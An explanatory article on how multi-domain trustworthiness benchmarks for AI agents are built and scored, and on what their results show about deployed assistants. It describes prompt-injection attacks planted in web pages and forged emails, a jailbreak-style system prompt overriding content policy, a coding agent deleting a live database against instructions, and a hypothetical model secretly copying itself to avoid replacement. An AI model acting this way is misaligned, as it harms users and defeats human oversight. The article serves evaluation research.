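# Multi-domain trustworthiness benchmarks for AI agents, and what their scores show about deployed assistants

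## What is a multi-domain trustworthiness benchmark for AI agents?

A multi-domain trustworthiness benchmark for AI agents is a set of tests in which an AI system does practical work in several fields, such as email, payments, coding and health. Researchers record whether it did the job and whether it leaked private data, gave a false account of its work, caused damage or went beyond what its user had authorised. Each test case, or scenario, consists of a task, an environment to work in and a chance to behave well or badly. A judge (a rule, a program, a person or another AI model) then decides whether the run counts as a failure. Publishers often reduce the results to one number, which developers, buyers and officials may take as evidence about products in everyday use.

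### Agents, models and deployed assistants

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, such as reading a file, running a command and checking the result, until it finishes or gives up. Testers therefore have to check the effects of an agent's actions as well as the text it produces. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

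Mistakes also do more harm when the system can change things. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a live production database holding records for more than a thousand users. It did so during a code freeze, despite instructions to get human approval for any change.

An agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, files and memory and runs it step by step. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety over many turns, treats the harness as a control layer that determines which actions the model can take, what it can observe and what persists. A deployed assistant is an agent in real use, so its behavior also depends on the product's instructions, the permissions a customer has granted, safeguards such as approval steps, and the users. Two companies can therefore sell assistants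 that are built on the same model but behave quite differently.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that difference can come from the harness. They ran four models in each of three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes) and two more models in OpenClaw alone. Each of their 128 cases pairs an ordinary task with a hostile instruction, which they planted in something the agent will read while doing the task, such as a web page, a plugin's description or a set-up guide. All runs take place in a sandbox with mock services. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot.

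The models' ranking also changed. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded about equally often against GLM-5.2 (54.7% of runs) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (54.0%). In Hermes, they succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.4% of runs, nearly three times GLM-5.2's rate. The standard deviations across three repeats were about two to four points for these results, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The choice of model still makes a large difference. MiniMax M3 had less than half the attack success rate of Kimi K2.6 in all three harnesses. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both ran in the Codex harness and each passed 97.2% of the tasks that measure competence, yet their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. *HarnessSafe* (2026) concludes that a safety claim is meaningful only if it specifies at least the model and the harness.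 That seems right as a minimum, though a customer's assistant also has permissions and users that the pairing tested in the laboratory probably lacked.

### Domains and trust dimensions

People call a benchmark "multi-domain" if it sets tasks in several domains (fields of activity such as banking, coding or travel) or if it measures several trust dimensions, which are properties such as safety, privacy, truthfulness or robustness (steady behaviour when inputs are noisy or hostile). A benchmark can have one kind of breadth without the other. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers eight dimensions, from crisis identification to resistance to sycophancy, all within mental health. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) draws its tasks from medicine, finance and factual questions, and computes one composite trust score for each action.

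A benchmark with both kinds of breadth would need scenarios for every cell of a grid like the small one below. Each cell lists one failure that an agent could commit in such a scenario.

| Domain | Safety | Privacy | Truthfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Deletes messages that the user wanted to keep | Forwards a colleague's medical note to a client | Reports a message as sent when sending failed | Obeys an instruction hidden in an incoming message |
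| Payments | Pays a large bill without the required approval | Copies card details into an invoice | Confirms a refund that never went through | Changes a supplier's account number because a forged letter asks for it |
| Coding | Deletes a live database during a code freeze | Puts customer records in a public test file | Reports that tests pass without running them | Installs a malicious package that a project file recommends |
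| Health | Misses signs of a crisis and fails to alert a person | Shows one patient's record to another | Invents a dose instead of looking it up | Alters a prescription request after reading a tampered document |

Sixteen cells is a modest grid, and it is already expensive to fill. If Bai and colleagues had spread their 128 cases evenly over it, each cell would hold eight, and a single case that went the other way would move a cell's failure rate by 12.5 points. (They actually divided their cases by six phases of a harness's operation, such as configuration and recovery from incidents, with 21 or 22 cases in each.)

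Existing benchmarks leave much of such a grid uncovered. Qi and colleagues audited seven well-known benchmarks, including AgentBench, WebArena and AgentDojo. None had operational limits, social context or the severity of consequences as a core target, and all seven covered social context only minimally. The researchers relied on their own judgement and were proposing a replacement, so their audit illustrates the gap more than it measures it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that no benchmark tests whether an agent's goals drift over hours or days of operation, and that benchmarks for attacks on an agent's memory are only nascent.

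Researchers also disagree on which domains to score. Qi and colleagues define trustworthiness through five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses eight dimensions, including governance, human oversight and efficiency. Because the two schemes classify failures differently, two publishers could each report a "safety" score for the same agent but count different events. For example, if an agent obeys an instruction planted in a web page, the failure counts under robustness in the five-property scheme and under safety in the eight-dimension one. A leak of someone's personal data counts under social-ethical alignment in the first scheme and under safety in the second.

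The importance of each dimension of trustworthiness varies by domain. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), which deals with AI in education, treats the choice of dimensions as dependent on the deployment. Raza and colleagues give the example of a personal-care agent, which may need to hand a distressed user over to a human. An educational agent may instead need to keep to the evidence through a long conversation with a student who wants it to agree.

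### From judging answers to judging actions

The trust dimensions were used to assess language models before they were applied to agents. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assessed text from language models, mainly the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. To measure toxicity, it collected 25 continuations of each prompt and used an automatic detector to count the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. With a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), GPT-4 produced toxic text for 0.3% of the harmless prompts. With a system prompt that told it to disregard OpenAI's content policy and be rude, it did so for 100% of them. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse under hostile prompts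 of this kind, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

In 2024, *TrustLLM*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, widened the comparison to 16 models and more than 30 datasets. It set out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness and tested six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It discussed transparency and accountability but did not test them. More useful models were generally more trustworthy, though some, such as Llama 2, refused so many harmless requests that they became less useful. GPT-4 was the best model at recognising stereotypes, but its accuracy was only 65%.

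These results are dated, since they describe models several generations behind the ones in *HarnessRisk*. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a research workshop on trustworthy language processing, classes both benchmarks as snapshots of a single point in time. Their vocabulary has lasted better, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assesses language models on the same six dimensions as *TrustLLM*. Researchers also continue to build benchmarks that test answers. Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, built one for language diffusion models, which can fill in a passage in any order instead of from left to right.

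Raza and colleagues judge a language model by its output, but an agent by its trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of its actions. Privacy tests show why the difference matters. Wang and colleagues tested privacy partly by checking whether a model would complete email addresses from the Enron archive, a collection of company emails that had probably been in its training data. An agent with access to a mailbox can also forward whole emails, so a test of its privacy has to look at what it does as well as what it writes.

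An agent can look much safer when graded only on its warnings than when graded on whether attacks succeed. When GLM-5.2 ran in OpenClaw, it explicitly identified a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Those figures add up to 146.9%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the agent identified a risk and the attack still succeeded.

### What makes a score valid, and for whom

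Educational and psychological testers have long studied whether a score means what people take it to mean. They distinguish several kinds of validity, and a driving test can illustrate the ones that matter most for agents.

- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a score measures the property that it is supposed to measure. If candidates can pass by memorising the examiner's usual route, the score partly reflects memory.
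- **External validity** is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Someone who drives well on quiet streets at noon may not do so on an icy motorway at night.
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome. Candidates who pass with few faults should go on to have fewer crashes, and an insurer could check whether they do.

Qi and colleagues put the external-validity problem for agents in a formula. Let $a$ be an agent, $s$ a situation and $\mathbf{m}(a,s)$ the agent's results in that situation, one for each trust property. The trustworthiness of the agent in deployment is then the average

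$$T(a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{deploy}}}[\mathbf{m}(a,s)],$$

where $P_{\text{deploy}}$ describes how often each situation comes up in real use. A benchmark draws its situations from some other distribution, $P_{\text{bench}}$. Suppose an email assistant obeys one hidden instruction in five and otherwise never errs. A benchmark in which every message carries a hidden instruction would give it a failure rate of 20%. In an office where one message in a thousand carries one, it would fail on one message in 5,000. Neither figure is wrong. (The lower one isn't necessarily reassuring either: an organisation with 100,000 messages a day would see about 20 failures daily, and more if attackers took an interest in it.) The same caution applies to *HarnessRisk*, since all 128 of its cases contain an attack.

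In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, rather than to the test itself, and depends on how well the evidence supports the claims involved. Passing a driving test may justify letting someone drive a car, but not hiring them to drive a school bus. Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that evidence for an interpretation does not automatically justify a use based on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies this approach to AI evaluation. The first step in its procedure is to decide whether a claim concerns a criterion (roughly, a result one can observe directly) or a construct (an underlying property such as trustworthiness). The next step is to state the claim explicitly.

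People usually use the same score to support different claims. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, names developers, deployers and outside evaluators as the main audience. It also lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. NIST warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation goal.

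A developer choosing between two models needs to know which one misbehaves less often on their product's tasks, in their harness. The exact failure rates matter less than the order, but the order found in the benchmark's harness may not hold in the developer's. For example, the OpenClaw results alone give no reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the two models differ greatly in Hermes.

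A buyer needs to know how one configured product will behave. For example, a hospital that wants an assistant for its appointments desk needs to know that, with the hospital's permissions, records and staff, the assistant will rarely show a patient's details to the wrong person. A score for the underlying model is far from enough to show this. The hospital would also need evidence about the harness, the safeguards and the requests that reach the desk.

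A regulator has to defend the most ambitious claim, that across many products and millions of users, assistants that reach a certain score cause less serious harm than assistants that fall short. Only outcomes after release can establish that. The regulator would also have to defend using the score this way, because a pass mark with legal force gives developers a reason to train for the test. Kane argues that bad consequences can make a use of a score unacceptable even when the interpretation of the score is sound.

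## How is such a benchmark built, from scenario to score?

Builders of agent benchmarks mostly follow the same steps. They choose domains and risks, write scenarios, build an environment, decide which models and harnesses to test, run them, judge each run and total the results. Each step involves a choice that can change the final score, and readers cannot tell from the score alone what the builder chose.

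This section uses one invented scenario as an example at each step. A bakery owner asks an assistant that can read email and make payments to pay this week's £2,340 invoice from the flour mill. A later email in the mailbox, apparently from the mill, says the mill has changed banks and gives a new account number. The sender's address differs from the mill's usual one by a single letter, and an assistant that pays into the new account sends the money to a thief.

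Benchmarks can differ widely in the tasks they set and the kinds of agents they test, as three examples show. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday chores such as checking a bill or picking a restaurant. *MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that look at a screen and then click or type, as a person would. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on errands such as shopping within a budget. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues work for Wajo, and the main system they tested was the company's own assistant, Fo.

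| | ShellBench | MLA-Trust | Wajo's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2026 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
| Tasks | 100 everyday tasks | 34 high-risk interactive tasks | 104 completion tasks, 60 tasks with traps, 147 controls |
| Setting | Simulated personal workspaces | Websites and phone apps | Simulated businesses and people |
| Systems | 12 models in five harnesses | 13 agents | Three base models, Fo with and without its guardrails, OpenClaw |
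| Properties | Correctness, safety | Truthfulness, controllability, safety, privacy | Completion, trust |

### Choosing domains and risks

A builder can start from what might go wrong or from what people ask for. Yang and colleagues started from risk. They defined four dimensions of trust, including controllability, which means that the agent keeps to the user's goal without unnecessary steps or side effects. They then wrote high-risk tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and online shopping. With this approach, the bakery scenario would be a case of payment fraud. Koc and colleagues started from requests, so for them it would be a case of paying a bill, and the task writer would add the fraud as a complication.

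A benchmark that starts from risks gives no idea how often each one comes up, while starting from common requests tends to miss rare but serious dangers.

Researchers have also studied some risks much more than others. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks that record what agents do and compared them against ten categories of risk, including harmful requests from users, instructions planted in documents, mistakes with tools, corrupted memory and loss of human control. They found that benchmarks disproportionately test dangers from outside the agent, and that a count of the risks covered often overstates how deeply they have been tested.

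The forged email is one of these outside dangers. A version of the scenario without a thief would fill a bigger gap. For example, the owner might tell the assistant to clear every overdue bill by Friday, and the assistant might pay one that the owner is disputing, because that is the quickest way to meet the target.

### Sampling scenarios from real situations

After choosing a risk, the builder must choose specific scenarios, since even a task like paying an invoice can vary in many ways. Qi and colleagues argue that choosing this distribution of scenarios is now at least as big a difficulty in evaluating agents as choosing metrics. They propose that builders divide possible situations into regions by type of task, tools, length, social sensitivity and so on, then estimate how often the situations in each region arise in practice and how serious a failure there would be.

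From a finite set of scenarios $Q$, the builder can then estimate trustworthiness as a weighted average:

$$\hat{\mathbf{T}}_Q(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s \in Q} w(s)\,\mathbf{m}(a,s),$$

where $\mathbf{m}(a,s)$ is again the agent's set of results in situation $s$, $w(s)$ is the weight of that situation and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. If the weights are proportional to how often each situation occurs, the result estimates average behaviour in use. If the builder gives extra weight to costly situations, it becomes an assessment of risk and no longer estimates the average.

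The weights can change the score a great deal. Suppose that 97% of the bakery's invoices are routine, 2.9% come with a genuine change of account and 0.1% come with a forged one. Suppose the assistant handles 99%, 90% and 60% of these properly, respectively. Counting the three types equally gives a score of 83%, while weighting them by frequency gives 98.7%. If a mistake over a forged invoice costs a thousand times as much as a mistake over either of the others, weighting by frequency times cost gives 79%. Only the frequency-weighted score is a forecast of the share of invoices the assistant will handle properly.

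Qi and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing which scenarios to include:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q \subseteq \mathcal{S}}\,[\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q) + \beta\,\mathrm{Risk}(Q) + \eta\,\mathrm{Comp}(Q) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Red}(Q)].$$

The first term rewards a set that covers the space $\mathcal{S}$ of situations, and the second rewards scenarios with serious consequences. The third rewards scenarios that combine several pressures, such as a forged invoice that arrives while the bank's website is failing and the owner is in a hurry. The fourth penalises near-duplicates. The paper presents this as a design principle rather than a fixed recipe, which seems fair because its argument doesn't determine the four coefficients.

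The proposal depends on having a population of real situations to sample from, and few builders have one. The companies that run assistants hold the logs, which are full of private correspondence, and a new product has no logs. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's share of forged invoices may predict next year's poorly. Qi and colleagues suggest using incident reports, libraries of known attacks and expert judgement alongside deployment logs, but their own 100 scenarios are synthetic. They made the hostile ones harder to distinguish between modern models, and they say the next step is to link the scenarios to deployment logs.

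ShellBench comes closer than most benchmarks to drawing its tasks from a defined population. Koc and colleagues began with 10,456,576 requests that people had made to personal AI assistants, grouped them by similarity, and took the 250 largest clusters. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then read 100 requests from each cluster to check that the cluster was coherent. It wrote a description of a typical scenario for each of the 233 clusters that passed, and developers built the tasks from these descriptions.

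Even so, there are several reasons not to read ShellBench as a fair sample of what people ask for:

- The users had opted in to sharing their requests and had instructions not to disclose private information, so the requests probably under-represent the situations in which an assistant could leak something.
- Taking the largest clusters removes uncommon requests, and some dangerous ones are probably among them.
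- Each finished task counts equally, however many people make that kind of request.
- Reviewers took difficulty into account, using trial runs by two models. If they turned away tasks that agents find easy, pass rates would be higher on ordinary requests.

The last of these was partly intentional. Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted "a good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals". A task that every model passes doesn't show which model is better, even if it is the task users request most. Outsiders cannot check how much the 100 tasks differ from the original requests, because Koc and colleagues cannot release the requests for privacy reasons.

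### Writing the trap and its control

Given a description such as "pay a supplier's invoice", the builder still has to decide what the owner says, what is in the mailbox, what the assistant could find out and which outcome would be right. Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that most of the benchmark's tasks contain a complication, such as outdated records, accounts that look alike or potentially malicious instructions.

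If a scenario contains only a trap, an assistant can pass by never taking actions such as paying someone. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore matched every trap with a control that differs in one detail, which makes acting the right choice. In one kind of trap, the user says something like "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they have not approved. The assistant should ask before sending it. If it asks, the user says no in the trap and yes in the control, where the assistant must then send the message. In the privacy traps, a private detail could reach people who should not see it. In the matching controls, the recipient needs that detail, so an assistant that removes everything personal fails.

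For the bakery, the control would contain the same request and a message about a new account, but the mill really has changed banks and the owner has already confirmed the number, so the assistant should pay. Running both versions lets the builder distinguish an assistant that checks from one that merely refuses.

Task writers also make mistakes, and they may shape tasks to get past reviewers. For ShellBench, two people independently checked each simulated workspace before its developer wrote the full task, and two senior reviewers then had to accept the finished version. The team permanently dropped any task that failed review more than three times, so that developers could not keep adjusting it until it passed. This kind of review catches unfair or unrealistic tasks, but it doesn't add situations that nobody thought of.

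### Why not simply ask the model?

Once the scenario is written, the builder could save a lot of money by turning it into a question, such as "A supplier appears to have changed its bank details, but the email address is slightly wrong. Would you pay?" Many assessments of language models use questions like this. One item from the *TrustLLM* benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal.

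Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to such questions are a poor guide to what an agent would do. Treating the answers as evidence about deployment means assuming that they generalise to the same model inside a harness, and that behaviour generalises across real situations. The paper focuses on the first assumption and gives four reasons to doubt it.

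The inputs differ, because a question states the relevant facts and usually makes the moral issue obvious. In their example, a model learns from an email that its developer will replace it tomorrow. The question version states this in a few sentences and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. In the agent version, the news appears in a cheerful company email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. Similarly, the question about the bakery states that one letter in the address is wrong, and noticing that error is the hardest part of the task.

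A model answering a question often picks from a few options, whereas an agent builds a course of action from many small steps, each of which may look harmless. An agent also adapts to feedback as it works. The harness changes how the model processes the problem, because it supplies memory and prompts the model to plan.

The most persuasive evidence they cite concerns harmful requests. Models that usually refuse such a request in conversation often carry it out when they run as agents, even without a special prompt to defeat their safety training. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Yang and colleagues report something similar from MLA-Trust, where agents carried out harmful tasks over several steps that the models on their own would typically have rejected. Bai and colleagues' runs of GLM-5.2, described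 earlier, are consistent with this, since the agent usually pointed out the risk but the attack often succeeded anyway.

Some of the other evidence is weaker for this purpose. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, against 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that tools make a model more capable, but a more capable model could still describe its own conduct accurately. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

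Questions can still show whether a model knows what it ought to do, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept such uses, including testing whether a model can predict people's ethical judgements. The problem arises when a publisher presents the answers as a measure of how an agent will behave. The second assumption is also a problem for tests of action, because an agent that pays the right account in a simulated bakery may not do so in a real one.

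### Building the environment and the simulated user

The builder needs an environment where the agent can act and be observed. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks, and 34 of them use a sandbox, an environment from which nothing can reach the outside world. For the bakery, the sandbox might contain a mock mailbox, a mock bank and a list of contacts. No real money moves, and the builder can restore the starting state before every run.

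Benchmark designers also have to judge how much other material to include, because a trap is easy to spot in a mailbox with only two messages. ShellBench's workspaces contain a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages, many of them irrelevant to the request. Yang and colleagues had their agents use websites and apps such as Amazon, GitHub and Mastodon. On websites, the agent receives a screenshot and the structure of the page, describes its next action in words, and turns that into a click or some typing on a particular element. It then repeats the process with the new state of the page. Real sites provide realistic clutter, but they also change, so another laboratory may not be able to repeat the test exactly. Li and colleagues found that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

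The builder also decides which tools the agent gets, and 26 of the 40 benchmarks provide only a constrained set. A constrained set can leave out the tool needed for the best action. A careful bookkeeper who received the mill's message would call the mill on the number already on file. An assistant without a telephone can only ask the owner, pay or do nothing, so the benchmark can't measure whether it would have called. Olieslagers and colleagues gave their simulated businesses phone lines as well as websites and inboxes. The simulated people, such as a landlord or a vendor, write back and sometimes make requests of the assistant.

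Olieslagers and colleagues used another language model to play the user, so that the agent could ask questions and get answers. Each task states in advance what the user wants, and the simulated user answers from that alone, for at most two rounds in conversations and five in web errands. It never volunteers the answer, so the bakery's simulated owner would say they know nothing about a new account only if the agent asked. About 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong, and the team excluded the 32 runs in which a wrong answer changed the grade.

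A busy owner is harder to simulate. A real owner may approve a request during the morning rush without reading it. The simulated owner always considers the question, which favours assistants that rely on asking. On the tasks with traps, the simulated owner replied to Fo 0.82 times per run, against 0.23 to 0.50 times for the base models, so Fo's score could fall further if real owners are less attentive.

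### Choosing the systems and running them

Builders next choose which models and harnesses to run in the environment. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much a model works through a problem before it answers). One model could not run in Hermes without changes to the harness, which left 59 model-harness pairs. With 100 tasks, that makes 59 × 100 × 3 × 3 = 53,100 runs. Cost is one reason builders test fewer combinations than they would like. GPT-6 Astra's 4,500 runs cost about $5,000 before grading, at an estimated average of $1.10 per run.

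In ShellBench, the harness made little difference to safety. Among the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety requirement, and the choice of harness for 4.7%. The safest and least safe harnesses were 3.0 percentage points apart. This seems hard to reconcile with *HarnessRisk*, where the harness greatly affected how often attacks succeeded.

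The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Every case in *HarnessRisk* contains an attack, and harnesses may vary a lot in how they treat text from outside. Many of ShellBench's safety requirements call for ordinary care, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply or ignoring an out-of-date record, and that care may depend mainly on the model. If so, a builder who tests only everyday chores could conclude that the harness hardly matters for safety, and a buyer whose assistant reads messages from strangers would be wrong to rely on that conclusion.

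Olieslagers and colleagues varied the harness in a different way. They ran three models with a one-sentence instruction and a common set of tools, then Fo's harness without its guardrails (checks that run before an action takes effect), and then all of Fo, to show what the guardrails add. They could not include the commercial assistants closest to Fo, because those run only inside their makers' services and outside software cannot operate them. They used OpenClaw instead, with the same access to accounts but fewer tools, and they attribute part of its shortfall to the missing tools.

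Closed products are therefore easy to leave out of a benchmark, even though many people use them. Testers can operate them by hand, but then they can complete far fewer runs. Wajo's blog post *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which has the same title as the paper, describes Assistant Benchmark, a project that tests products by hand. Its testers score each product from 1 to 10 on one task per dimension and report the score from the latest run.

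### Judging the runs

After each run, a judge has to decide what happened. In the bakery scenario, much of this can be done with a simple rule that fails the run if any money reached the new account. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 28 score by rules. Rules take few resources to apply and give the same verdict every time, but they only catch failures their author anticipated. Suppose the assistant sends the mill's "accounts department" the bakery's full bank statement to prove its identity, but then pays the old account. The run passes because no money reached the new account, even though the thief now has the bank statement.

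*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* criticizes most safety benchmarks for scoring final outputs or end states, although many violations happen midway through a run. It audits the whole run instead, on 210 tasks in eight domains. Olieslagers and colleagues check both the end state and the steps leading to it. They first look at each business's records and each mailbox, then at the record of the assistant's steps, for example to see whether it asked before paying. They use language models to judge only what these checks cannot settle.

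Koc and colleagues rely much more on a model. For 90 of their 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol opens the files the agent created or changed and checks whether each of several short statements is true. The other ten tasks have code tests. GPT-6.1 Sol makes errors, as any judge does, and it is also one of the 12 models being compared.

The builder must also decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. Fo's guardrails hold a message before it is sent and let the user reject it. Olieslagers and colleagues report that the assistant still tries to send much the same unrequested emails with these guardrails as without them. They count only actions that take effect, so a blocked email is not a violation. Qi and colleagues count an attempted forbidden action as a violation even when a safeguard blocks it. The first rule suits a buyer who wants to know how the product will affect other people. The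 second is better for someone who wants to know how the agent would behave if the safeguard failed or if no safeguard covered the situation.

### Totalling the results

Of the benchmarks in the survey, 24 measure only safety, not whether the agent did its job. An assistant that never completed a task would score very well on many of these. A benchmark can instead measure both safety and correctness on the same run, as ShellBench does. Of its 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness requirement, but 2,589 of those (9.9%) failed a safety requirement, which a test of correctness alone would have missed.

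The ShellBench task closest to the bakery example asks the agent to reconcile freight charges. In 214 of 531 runs (40.3%), the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. This is worrying for anyone who plans to let an agent handle bills, although the figure comes from one task and pools all 12 models, from strongest to weakest.

Category totals also depend on which requirements the builder puts in each category. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often is that a parent's plan for the day must make sure someone collects a child from school. Agents failed it in 422 of 531 runs. An answer can fail just by not mentioning the school, and Koc and colleagues think the same is true of six of the ten most-failed safety requirements in those tasks. The "safety" score therefore partly measures how complete the answers are, although forgetting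 a child is also a safety problem.

The safety score partly measures whether the agent produced any output. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety requirement in 20.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 9.4%, a gap of about 11 points. When Koc and colleagues considered only runs in which the agent left files behind, the gap fell to 6.8 points. An assistant that crashes before it opens the bakery's mailbox fails to protect the owner but does them no harm, and most people would want to know whether a failed run was a crash or a harmful action.

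Combining requirements into one verdict loses more detail. A ShellBench run passes only if it meets every requirement. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind its decision. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, and 331 failed solely because they left out file names. Those 331 runs received the same grade as a run that sent the group to a closed restaurant. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their safe-or-unsafe verdicts do not capture how much harm a failure would do.

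Olieslagers and colleagues report two main scores. Completion is the share of ordinary errands the assistant finished on its own. Among runs that contain a trap, the trust rate is the share in which the assistant took no action the user had not agreed to.

| System | Errands completed | Trust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% |
| Base models (three) | 50–64% | 59–75% |
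| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% |

Fo achieved the user's goal without any violation in 85% of trap runs, compared with 48% to 66% for the base models and 50% for OpenClaw. On the controls, where the assistant should go ahead, Fo did so in 91% of runs and the base models in 94% to 95%, so its caution made it slightly less likely to act when it should.

Wajo had an obvious interest in the result. As precautions, its team declared the main comparison before the runs, published raw counts and used controls that penalise refusal. But the company designed both the traps and the guardrails, and its blog post describes the test situations as the kind of action that Fo is built to catch. The paper reports that where no guardrail covers a situation, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, Fo commits the user as readily as it does with the guardrails switched off. The 94% therefore depends on how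 well the traps match the guardrails, and traps designed outside the company might match them less well.

ShellBench has a similar conflict of interest, since its lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation and OpenClaw is one of the five harnesses tested. OpenClaw had the highest average pass rate, but only by 45.23% to Pi's 45.22%, so there is little reason to suspect that result. Wajo's presentation deserves more caution, because Wajo placed two rival products, Muse and Instinct, on a chart by judgement without testing either. The chart, at the top of its blog post, shows both well away from Fo, which is in the top right corner.

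## How do grading rules change who looks trustworthy?

A benchmark's grading rules determine which runs are scored, what counts as harm and who judges it. Two publishers could apply different but reasonable rules to the same logs and rank the agents in opposite orders.

### Agents that are safe because they fail

If a benchmark reports the share of runs without harm, an assistant's failure to complete a task can raise its score. For example, an assistant that can't find an invoice can't pay it into a thief's account, so the run counts as harmless.

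Suppose two assistants, X and Y, each attempt 100 payment tasks, and a third assistant refuses all of them. A judge assigns each run one of four outcomes.

| Assistant | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Runs without harm | Successes without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 16 | 54 | 6 | 78% | 60% |
| Y | 56 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 66% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

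X looks safer than Y by the share of runs without harm, and Y looks safer than X by the share of successes without harm. The two measures are related by

$$H = pq + (1-p)r,$$

where $H$ is the share of runs without harm, $p$ is the share of tasks the assistant completes, $q$ is the share of its successes that are safe and $r$ is the share of its failures that are safe. For X this gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. Whenever $r$ is larger than $q$, as it is for X, an assistant can raise $H$ simply by failing more often.

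Which assistant is better depends on how the owner would use it. If she hands over each invoice once and deals with the failures herself, X causes less harm, with 22 harmful runs against Y's 34. But X pays only 24 invoices properly, so it has 0.92 harmful runs for each properly paid invoice, against 0.61 for Y. Counting only successes, however, ignores Y's ten unsafe failures. A publisher can avoid most of these problems by printing all four counts.

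*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents that browse websites, use phones or control simulated robots. AutoGLM completed 2.6% of the phone tasks but caused no harm in 42.1% of runs. GPT-4-1106-Preview caused no harm in 79.2% of phone runs, but it failed the task in about three-quarters of those harmless runs. The paper describes the safety rates on phones as artificially inflated.

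The results for models that plan a robot's actions show how much the denominator matters. The last column here is each model's safe successes divided by all its successes.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs without harm | Successes without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 55.3% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 41.6% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 57.8% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
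| GPT-5 | 65.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 13.7% | 30.4% | 45.5% |

RoboBrain falls from first place to last. The paper credits it with stronger safety awareness, but its lead comes from safe failures, which made up 16% of its runs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL Instruct. (InternVL's rise to first place means little, because it completed fewer than one task in seven.)

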